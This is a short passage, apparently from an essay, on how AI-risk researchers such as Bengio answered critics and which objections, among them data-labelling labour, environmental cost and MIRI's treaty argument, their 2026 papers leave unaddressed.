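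Bengio has mostly answered critics with arguments, especially in his July 2024 essay. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Casper and Mindermann list non-agentic AI among the research priorities for 2026, as a safer check on AI agents, and LawZero's Sam Ramadori is among the contributors. That priority more likely came from Bengio's own research than from pressure by skeptics or halt advocates.

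### Objections without a reply

The authors have left some complaints unaddressed. Neither version of the *Science* paper nor the September 2026 paper discusses the workers who label training data or the environmental impact of AI. The September 2026 paper also does not address MIRI's argument for a treaty or the charge that talk of autonomous machines shifts blame away from companies.

The authors' silence on an objection is hard to interpret. They may think it is wrong, consider it outside their subject, or never have read it. Most of the critics did not mention a roadmap, so the authors may not have realised that an objection applied to their own plans and needed an answer.
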